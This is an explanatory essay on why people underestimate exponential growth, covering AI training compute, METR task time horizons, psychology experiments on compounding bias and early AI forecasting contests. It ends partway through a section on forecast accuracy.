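# Why exponential AI trends are hard to intuit, and how conditional step-by-step reasoning makes transformative timelines feel realistic

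## What is exponential growth, and what in AI has grown that way?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period of time. If a quantity triples every year, its yearly gain triples too, whereas a quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount every year, such as 100 units. Several quantities in artificial intelligence have grown exponentially for years, including the computation developers use to train a model and the length of the programming tasks that models can finish. People tend to judge such growth as closer to linear than it is, which psychologists call exponential growth bias.

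The error matters most for forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of these forecasts rest on conditional probability, which is the probability of one event assuming another has happened. An example is the chance that AI takes over most programming by 2030, given that today's trends continue until 2028.

### The arithmetic

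The growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in one period, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a quantity starts at N0 and has a doubling time of d, its size after a time t is

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/d)

with t and d in the same units. To turn a yearly growth factor into a doubling time in years, divide the logarithm of 2 by the logarithm of the factor. For growth of 5x a year this gives 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months.

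Suppose something starts at 1 and grows 5x a year. One observer predicts its growth by multiplying by five each year. Another sees it rise from 1 to 5 in the first year and assumes it will keep gaining 4 a year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 5 each year | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| Add 4 each year | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |

After one year the two observers agree. After two years the estimate from the one who adds is too low by a factor of nearly three, and after four years by a factor of 37. The final year accounts for 500 of the total increase of 624, so anyone who checks at the end of year three has seen only about a fifth of the four-year increase.

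Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Each tenfold step is an order of magnitude. Exponential growth appears on such a chart as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. Growth of 5x a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

### Training compute

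Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, floating-point operations) used to train a model. It is the best-measured input to AI, and the example above uses its actual growth rate. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI (updated 5 November 2026), estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Over that period, the trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold.

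The rate is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's summary of its findings, as it appeared online in July 2026, gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year. The difference compounds, so growth over four years would be 256x at the low end and 1,296x at the high end.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training rises 3.5x a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured growth of 5x a year. The match is probably a little lucky, since the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. But in a longer series, which shows training compute growing 4.4x a year since 2010, Epoch AI also attributes most of the rise to higher spending and less of it to better hardware.

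As of July 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP. For a small vision network that the University of Montreal published in May 2010, Epoch AI lists 3.5×10^14 FLOP. If a chart with an ordinary scale showed Grok 4 as a bar one kilometre high, the Montreal network's bar would be less than a nanometre high. Charts of training compute usually use a logarithmic scale to fit both on one page, which makes it easy to forget how large the gap is.

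No one has published compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so only their developers know whether the newest are on, above or below the trend line. Chip sales are a partial substitute, and they have grown more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. That figure includes chips used to run models as well as train them, so it does not translate directly into the size of the largest training run.

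### "AI and Compute"

An older measurement made this trend famous. OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) compared AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, with AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system of 2017. Training compute had risen 300,000-fold, which is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, one every 3.4 months, or roughly 10x a year. An addendum extended the series back to the perceptron of 1959 and showed that before 2012 compute had doubled about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law.

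OpenAI used two methods to estimate the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. The first was to count the operations directly. For AlexNet, that meant multiplying 1.2 million images by 90 passes through them, by 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, by 2 because each step is two operations, and by 3 because training runs backwards through the network as well as forwards, which gives about 4.7×10^17 FLOP. The second was to work from the hardware. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, which comes to about 5.0×10^17 FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their rated speed. OpenAI found that the two methods often agreed quite well where it could use both, but it claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three. That would be too imprecise for most purposes, but it is good enough for a trend of this size, because a factor of three is fewer than two doublings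 out of 18.

Growth since then has been slower, though still exponential. If compute had grown 10x a year from AlphaGo Zero onwards, the largest training run would have reached nearly 10^31 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Grok 4 used less than a ten-thousandth of that. A forecaster in 2018 could therefore have been right that compute would keep growing exponentially and still have overestimated its level by four orders of magnitude by assuming the wrong doubling time. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but added that past trends are not enough to show how long a trend will last.

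### Data and model size

OpenAI's counting rule also ties compute to the two other inputs that people usually quote. Developers count training data in tokens, the pieces of text (a short word, or part of a long one) that a language model reads. They measure model size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. In a language model each parameter takes part in roughly one multiply-and-add step for every token, so the same factors of 2 and 3 give a simple approximation:

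training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Compute can grow because the model gets bigger, because it is trained on more data, or both. The table applies the rule to some well-documented models. The parameter and token counts come from the developers' technical reports, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

| Model (developer, year) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
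|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | no count given | – |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3×10^23 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6×10^23 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 3×10^24 |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8×10^23 |
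| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4×10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3×10^24 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 5×10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3×10^24 |

Token counts in the table rise 120-fold from GPT-3 to Qwen3, in just under five years. That is about 2.6x a year, or a doubling every eight or nine months. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two models. Kimi K2 came out a few months after Qwen3 and used fewer than half as many tokens, so ending with it instead would give a slower rate.

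GPT-3 came out about 15 months after GPT-2 and had more than 100 times as many parameters, but model size has not kept growing at that pace. One reason is a 2022 result from DeepMind, which trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on about five times as much text, and it did better on nearly every test. Developers concluded that their models had been too large for the amount of data they were trained on, and they used more of the later increases in compute to train on more text.

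The other reason is that the meaning of a parameter count has changed. GPT-3 uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model contains many sub-networks and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Total parameters are all the numbers the model stores, and active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. The formula for compute uses active parameters. Kimi K2 has nearly six times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but less than a fifth as many active ones. Google researchers described a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, so even total parameter counts show little growth between then and 2025.

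Leading developers have mostly stopped publishing these figures for their most capable models. OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave no parameter count, training compute or dataset size. The remaining public figures are for open models, which have used far less compute than frontier models. Llama 3.1, the largest in the table, used less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. Of the three inputs, compute has a long and fairly steady record of exponential growth, data has a shorter and less steady one, and parameter counts grew very rapidly until 2020 and irregularly afterwards.

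### The length of tasks that models can finish

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is the growth of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

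METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. AI agents (models plus software that lets them use tools) then attempt the same tasks, with six independent runs at each one. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes an earlier version of the procedure with about eight runs per task.

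The last step is a curve. For each model METR fits a logistic function that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h the fraction is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it is always shorter. If β were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

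A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works on its own. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they finish. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task suite. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human used for comparison is closer to a new hire than to an experienced colleague who knows the project, so an insider would often do the same job in less time.

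Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, sets out the series in round numbers:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is much less reliable than the others. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and few harder ones remained to establish an upper limit. The long tasks also have the least human data. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to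 the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then built harder tasks and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology news site The Information for the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The update also included work that depends on judgment, where the models did much worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The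 working-week figure therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, not to office work in general.

### How fast is the time horizon doubling?

The doubling time depends on which years are included. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. Later fits, which include more models, also suggest a faster pace. A dashboard of METR's published results by the writer Dror Poleg, in *Old/New*, shows METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days over the whole series and about 129 days for models since 2023. The figures in the two right-hand columns below are calculated.

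| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original suite (METR) | about 7 months | 3.3x | 11x |
| Whole series, later fit (Poleg) | about 188 days | 3.8x | 15x |
| Since 2023 (Poleg) | about 129 days | 7x | 50x |
| November 2026 update (Faisal) | about 3.6 months | 10x | 100x |

All of these rows describe exponential growth, and METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nine after two years. Two people can both say they accept METR's trend and still expect very different things, depending on which doubling time they have in mind. Newsroom America mistakenly attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot. The 2025 paper gave about seven months, and four months is closer to the fits for recent models.

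The series rises from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 35 months. That is a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings, which works out to one doubling every 4.7 months. Using the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, and using the high end gives 3.5 months. The doubling time therefore stays within a fairly narrow range even though the measurement might be off by a factor of five.

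*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent and more careful reanalysis, reached a similar conclusion while treating the human completion times as uncertain. Some tasks had only a few human attempts, some had failed attempts that METR's averages leave out, and a few had no successful attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

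This follows from the formula at the start. An error that makes every task look twice as long as it really is doubles N0 but leaves d unchanged, so the line on a logarithmic chart shifts upwards and keeps its slope. An error can change the slope only if its relative size varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, whose faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. The public data cannot rule this out. The choice of tasks can also change the slope, and METR acknowledges that its trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix.

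Some measures of output do not look exponential. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of overall model capability, has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This need not conflict with METR's exponential curve. Each equal step in decibels multiplies the power of a sound, and a capability index may work similarly. Whether a trend looks exponential depends on the unit. METR's chart uses hours of human work, which most people can picture, and this probably explains much of the chart's fame.

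All of these curves are public. Many people who follow AI accept them but are still surprised by what the curves lead to.

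## How strongly do people underestimate exponential growth, and why?

People underestimate exponential growth more when it is faster or lasts longer. Over a single period, most people make no mistake. At 5% a year for 20 years, a person who ignores compounding gives an estimate about 25% too low. Over ten doublings, the same person expects 11-fold growth when the true growth is 1,024-fold. Psychologists have measured this error since the 1970s, and economists have since linked it to debt and savings. Researchers agree that the error is common and often large, but they disagree about its cause.

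### Pollution and duckweed

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on how people estimate exponential growth. They showed people a pollution index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before. If that growth continues, the answer is about 22,000.

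Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe the 1975 answers with a simple formula. If each number in the series is e^b times the one before, people continue it as if the factor were only

c · e^(s·b)

where s is the share of the exponent that they take into account and c is a general willingness to give large numbers. Someone who extrapolates correctly has s = 1 and c = 1. In the 1975 experiments c was 1 or slightly more, but s was typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, s = 0.2 and c = 1 means multiplying by 1.2 each year instead of 2.7, which leads to about 400 after five years. That is less than 2% of 22,000. Predicting one year at a time did not help, because people used the same low factor at every step, although a later experiment on Covid-19 cases found that intermediate steps did reduce the error.

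The 1975 study is still widely cited, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed" and presents it as a reminder of how readily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth. Hamann therefore assumes that the bias is real. The exact figures from 1975 should carry little weight, but the case for the bias doesn't depend on them, because it also rests on later experiments that used different people, different tasks and sometimes payment for correct answers.

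Another problem with the pollution task is that five numbers do not determine a curve. The simplest polynomial through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches about 4,400 five years later, so a person could fit all the data perfectly and still appear to underestimate the growth by a factor of five. An answer of 400, though, is much too low whether the curve is polynomial or exponential.

In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether more data would help. They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden series that covered the same rise with three, five or seven numbers. For example, the rise from 3 to 148 appeared as 3, 20, 148 for some students and as 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 for others. The students had 20 seconds for each problem and were told to assume that growth would continue uninhibited. The table compares their answers for this series with three ways of continuing it. The straight-line column is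 simple arithmetic, and the last column comes from the lines Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' answers.

| Numbers shown | Straight line from the last gap | Simplest polynomial | Exponential | Students' typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 404 | 737 | about 8,100 | about 780 |
| 5 | 520 | 2,625 | about 8,100 | about 440 |
| 7 | 580 | 4,035 | about 8,100 | about 320 |

Students gave worse answers when they saw more data. The answers of those who saw seven numbers were less than half as large as the answers of those who saw three, and even the three-number group reached less than a tenth of the exponential value. In every group s was close to zero, which means the students' answers hardly depended on how steep the series was. They took the last number and multiplied it by roughly the same amount each time. The groups differed in c. According to Wagenaar and Timmers, a few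 big jumps gave students a general feeling that the answer would be large, but did not make them more sensitive to growth.

They had seen the same effect without numbers in three experiments published in 1979, in which people judged how fast duckweed was spreading over a pond. People still underestimated the growth, and again extrapolated worse when they had more observations. If this applies to real trends, someone who reads about a trend every week, and so sees many small steps, might expect less growth than someone who looks once a year.

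People extrapolate exponential series better when the numbers go down. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) used pairs of series that were mirror images of each other. In one pair, the first series rose through 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, and the second fell through 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403. The correct values five years later are 22,026 for the first and 3 for the second, and people find the second much easier to believe. Any growing quantity can be restated as a shrinking one. For example, as the number of people per square kilometre rises, the number of square metres per person falls.

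### Debt and savings

Most households encounter exponential growth as compound interest. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman brought the bias into economics in 2009, using a US government survey of household finances from 1977 and 1983. Respondents had to estimate the interest rate on a loan from its monthly repayments over a year, and 98% of them guessed too low. People with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, held less of their wealth in stocks and had lower net worth, but their long-term debt was no different.

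Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, point out weaknesses in that measure. It relied on one multi-step question, and respondents earned nothing for a correct answer. The direction of the error is also hard to interpret. A person who neglects compounding would overestimate the monthly rate from such a repayment plan, then underestimate the annual rate it compounds to. For the loans in the survey, Levy and Tasoff calculate that the two mistakes together lead to an underestimate of the annual rate.

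They therefore designed a more direct test and gave it to 569 members of a panel recruited to represent US households. Most of its ten questions compared two investments. In the first, asset A starts at $100 and grows by 10% each period, while asset B does not grow. How much would B have to be worth to equal A after 20 periods? The correct answer is $673, but someone who adds $10 a period would say $300. Participants had a week to answer and could use any tool they liked. They earned 80 cents for each answer within 10% of the truth and less for answers up to 50% off.

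### How Levy and Tasoff measure the bias

Levy and Tasoff describe each person by a single number, α. It is easiest to think of the person as dividing the interest between two accounts. A share α goes into an account where it earns interest in turn, and the rest goes under the mattress. For a constant growth rate i over T periods, the growth factor that this person perceives is

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) · i · T

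If α is 1, the part after the plus sign disappears and the person compounds correctly. If α is 0, the formula becomes 1 + iT, which is a straight line. The original version also allows the rate to change from one period to the next, so it has a product before the plus sign and a sum after it.

The table shows what the formula gives for different growth rates. The last row shows training compute growing 5x a year for four years.

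| Growth | Correct (α = 1) | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 | Linear (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for 20 periods | 2.65 | 2.51 | 2.14 | 2 |
| 10% for 20 periods | 6.73 | 5.80 | 3.65 | 3 |
| 100% for 10 periods | 1,024 | 614 | 63 | 11 |
| 400% for 4 periods | 625 | 449 | 89 | 17 |

With a savings account at 5%, even α = 0 leads to a fairly small error, and α = 0.9 leads to almost none. After ten doublings, the estimate is 40% too low with α = 0.9 and too low by a factor of 16 with α = 0.5. The same person can therefore estimate exponential growth well enough for everyday purposes but very badly when something doubles every few months.

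*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found this pattern in an experiment about the spread of a disease. With cases growing 9% a day, 65% of subjects showed the bias, and the median answer was 5,000 when the true value was about 13,000. With cases growing 26% a day, 90% showed it, and the median answer was 15,000 when the true value was almost a million. Both true values correspond to about 30 days of growth from just under 1,000 cases. Subjects did worst when judging how much difference it would make to cut the growth rate from 26% to 9%. The median answer was 8,600, and the true difference was about 986,000. This suggests that when a trend's growth rate is in dispute, people will see too little difference between a fast exponential and a slower one.

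Under the α formula, the same growth appears smaller when its rate is given for a shorter period, because there are more rounds of compounding to neglect. Levy and Tasoff mention a British payday lender that advertised loans at 1% a day. Over a year, this rate multiplies a debt by nearly 38, but a person with α = 0 would expect it to multiply the debt by less than five. The formula also fits Schonger and Sele's finding that fewer people are biased when they hear a doubling time of several days instead of a daily rate.

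### What Levy and Tasoff found

The median α was 0.53. A third of participants had an α within 0.001 of zero, and only 4% had one within 0.01 of 1. A person with the median α would expect ten doublings to multiply something by about 75.

In the questions about simple compound growth, a third of all answers exactly matched straight-line growth (α = 0), which random mistakes would not produce. Individual scores are less reliable than this overall pattern. Of the 126 people in the control group with an α of zero on the first ten questions, 62% had an α of zero again on a second set.

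Levy and Tasoff could match 296 participants to records of their savings. After adjusting for income, education, age and other factors, a person with α = 1 had 55% to 90% more in assets than a person with α = 0. The bias might not cause this difference, since people with more savings also have more opportunity to learn how interest works. Goda, Levy and colleagues, in *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, also found that people with the bias had saved less. If the relationship is causal, they estimate that eliminating both this bias and present bias, the tendency to favour the present over the future, would raise retirement savings by 12%, or by as much as 70% after correcting for measurement error.

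People often don't notice that they have the bias. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, cite Levy and Tasoff's 2017 follow-up paper on overconfidence for the finding that many non-experts overestimate their ability to judge exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered to sell people help with the arithmetic. The amount people were willing to pay was almost unrelated to how much the help would have improved their answers. Goda and colleagues found that people who were unaware of their biases had lower retirement savings, even after accounting for the effect of the biases themselves. People who don't know they are bad at compounding have no reason to look up the answer if they already feel sure it is $300.

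### Why do people underestimate it?

The simplest explanation, that people extend a straight line, fits only some of the evidence. A third of Levy and Tasoff's participants did this, and it would explain why the Leiden students' answers hardly depended on the growth rate. If a series grows 2.7-fold at each step, extending the last gap in a straight line for four more steps gives 3.5 times the last number. If the series grows fivefold, the result is 4.2 times, which is almost the same despite the much faster growth. But a straight line doesn't explain why more data made the students' estimates worse. In the table above, the straight-line answer rises slightly as students see more numbers, while their actual answers fall. And most people in the US sample allowed for some compounding, but not enough.

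Anchoring on the early values can explain the effect of extra data. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested that people judge growth from the first few gaps in a series. The series 3, 20, 148 starts with a gap of 17, so it seems to grow faster than the longer series 3, 5, 10, 20, which starts with gaps of 2 and 5. Anchoring also explains why people handle falling series better, since the biggest gaps in those come first. But the bias also appears when people are asked about $100 at 10% interest, where they have no early values to anchor on. Anchoring therefore cannot be the only cause, though it might make the error worse for people who look at data.

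Difficulty with mental arithmetic may explain some of the underestimation. Few people can work out 1.1 to the power of 20 in their heads, and the Leiden students had 20 seconds. But it does not explain the errors of Levy and Tasoff's participants well, because they had a week and could use a spreadsheet. The 6% who reported using an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, compared with 0.56 for those who did not. Some of that gap may exist because people who already understand compounding are more likely to use a calculator.

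One question separates arithmetic from understanding quite well. Participants were asked how much a person would need to invest for nine periods to match someone who invests a given amount for ten. The only difference is one period of interest, so there is no need to calculate either total. Three-quarters of participants correctly answered a standalone question about one period of growth, but only 19% got this one right, and 67% erred in the direction the bias predicts. Most did not see that they could simplify the problem. Arithmetic does cause some mistakes, and when the questions involved regular deposits, a third of answers were less than the total deposited.

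Another possibility is that people perceive large numbers as closer together than they are, or feel uncomfortable giving large answers. The results for falling series fit this explanation, because the correct answer there is a small number. So does the finding that the number of data points changed the students' willingness to give large answers but not their sensitivity to growth. But Levy and Tasoff also found cases in which the bias makes people guess too high. If an asset gains 10% and then loses 10%, it ends up 1% below where it started, even though the two rates average zero. In one question of this type, the asset had a positive average rate but ended where it began. Only 20% of people answered correctly, and 58% thought the asset would grow. Reluctance to give large numbers cannot explain that mistake, but neglect of compounding can.

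People may also underestimate exponential growth because they rarely experience it. In 1983, Gideon Keren studied Israelis, who had lived with high inflation. *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model* (Keren, 1984) lists that study among those in which people grossly underestimated exponential growth. So living with inflation did not remove the bias, though it may have reduced it. Levy and Tasoff found no relationship between α and age, which suggests that a few decades of dealing with loans and savings don't teach people to compound.

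Keren's 1984 paper was a reply in a dispute about how people arrive at their answers. Wagenaar and Keren thought that people recognise the series as exponential but use a growth rate that is too low. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that people use a polynomial instead, and that this fitted Keren's data better. The Leiden experiment had already produced evidence against Jones's view, because polynomials predict higher answers when people see more numbers. In the table above, the polynomial's prediction is close to the students' answers when they saw three numbers, but far too high when they saw five or seven. Keren replied that the underestimation was well documented, but that the calculations behind it were less clear.

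Schonger and Sele describe formulas of this kind as "as-if" models, which predict what people will believe without claiming to describe how they think. Levy and Tasoff also say that nobody should take the two accounts in their model literally. The evidence best supports a general tendency to add when one should multiply, which early values and difficulty with arithmetic can make worse.

### Reading exponential growth from a graph

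Early tests of graphs as a remedy were discouraging, even though a graph lets readers see the curve without calculating anything. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people extrapolated worse from graphs than from tables of numbers. Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of their participants a graph of how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rates, and let them choose how far ahead it ran. These participants did no better than the 384 who had no graph, although they could almost have read the answers to the simple compound-growth questions off it. Perhaps those who would have used the graph were already using a calculator.

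The difficulty is specific to curves. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots by pointing to a place on the graph or giving a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. This suggests that a logarithmic scale should help, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line.

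In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each predicted the course of 20 epidemic curves. They underestimated growth most when the scale was linear and the epidemic was already well advanced. A logarithmic scale brought predictions closer to the true values. Other researchers have found the opposite. In one study, professional ecologists read graphs more accurately on linear axes.

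Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, offer a convincing explanation for the disagreement, suggesting that each scale is good for a different task. They showed students in Vilnius made-up Covid-19 figures for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic and asked them all the same questions. Half the students saw a linear scale and half saw a logarithmic one. The analysis covered 95 students.

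| Question | Correct with linear scale | Correct with logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two intervals did Spain's cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The linear scale was much better for the first three questions, which ask what the graph shows, but the logarithmic scale was much better for the fourth, which asks what will happen next. The students also predicted the number of Czech cases on day 10, guessing too low with the linear scale and too high with the logarithmic one.

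Many students read the logarithmic scale as if it were linear. Spain's value on day 6 was halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which is about 300 on a logarithmic scale, but many students answered 500. In the question about intervals, 52% said that the two increases were the same because the steps on the page looked equally tall.

Most charts of AI trends have a logarithmic scale. If the Vilnius results carry over, readers of those charts will be fairly good at judging where the line is going but fairly bad at telling how large the next step is in ordinary units. They could correctly predict that a line will rise by another two gridlines without appreciating that this is a hundredfold increase.

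### Does mathematical training help?

Training helps less than one might hope, though the evidence is mixed. Levy and Tasoff found no relationship between α and education, sex or race, and Berg and colleagues note that the bias occurs even among people with advanced mathematical education. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that Ciccione and colleagues found a smaller bias among people who knew more mathematics, while one of Wagenaar's early studies found that mathematical sophistication made no difference. These last two studies relied on participants' own assessments of their mathematical knowledge.

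Melnik-Leroy and colleagues made a better comparison, between two groups of students. About half were studying computer science and had taken many mathematics courses, while the rest were studying foreign languages and had taken none at university. On the first attempt, the two groups did not differ significantly on any question. The computer science students may even have been more prone to one mistake. With the logarithmic scale, 62% of them read the halfway point as 500, compared with 31% of the language students, though a gap that size could be due to chance in groups this small.

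The students then received a short lesson on how to read the scales. Both groups improved, and the computer science students improved more. Mathematical training therefore seems to help people learn about the problem faster, but not to protect them from it beforehand, since someone who can solve exponential equations won't necessarily do so when they glance at a chart.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite one study in which explaining the bias to people reduced it and another in which it did not. Levy and Tasoff mention a more intensive attempt in rural China, where people's savings changed considerably after they received financial advice and a face-to-face explanation of compounding. Because they received both at once, it is hard to say how much of the change came from a better understanding of exponential growth.

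### From the laboratory to real trends

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers either state the growth rate or tell people to assume that growth will continue, so they can tell when an answer is wrong. With a real trend, people have to estimate the growth rate from imperfect data and judge how long it will last. Someone who predicts less growth than the exponential curve may be neglecting compounding, or may have good reasons to expect growth to slow. Schonger and Sele note that most real examples of exponential growth eventually run into limits, and that a logistic curve, which levels off, may be a better long-run model. The experiments therefore don't show how much of a low forecast about a real trend is due to bias.

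Asking about growth that has already happened avoids part of this problem. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates rose almost in a straight line, and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. An expectation that growth would slow cannot explain these errors, since the days were already over. Some participants may not have seen the latest figures, but that would not explain why they overestimated the earlier ones.

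Real forecasts can also be too high, even when the forecaster compounds perfectly. Extrapolating OpenAI's 2018 compute trend, for example, would have given an overestimate. The α formula takes the growth rate as given, so it can't capture errors in the assumed rate.

People who follow AI closely also rarely have to calculate compound growth in their heads. They have published charts, stated doubling times and computers, so they are in a similar position to the participants who used a calculator and came close to the correct answers. Underestimating compound growth should therefore be a smaller problem for them than for the public. If they are still surprised by where the trends lead, something else must be part of the reason.

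## Were the people who knew the AI trends still surprised?

People who knew the AI trends were mostly still surprised. Since 2021, several groups have asked people who follow AI closely for numerical forecasts of its progress, and later checked them against the results. Most forecasts of AI capabilities were too low, including those of AI researchers and of forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. But some forecasts were accurate, a few were too high, and the most famous error had little to do with compounding.

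### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The best-known benchmarks are MATH, a set of math contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

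| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

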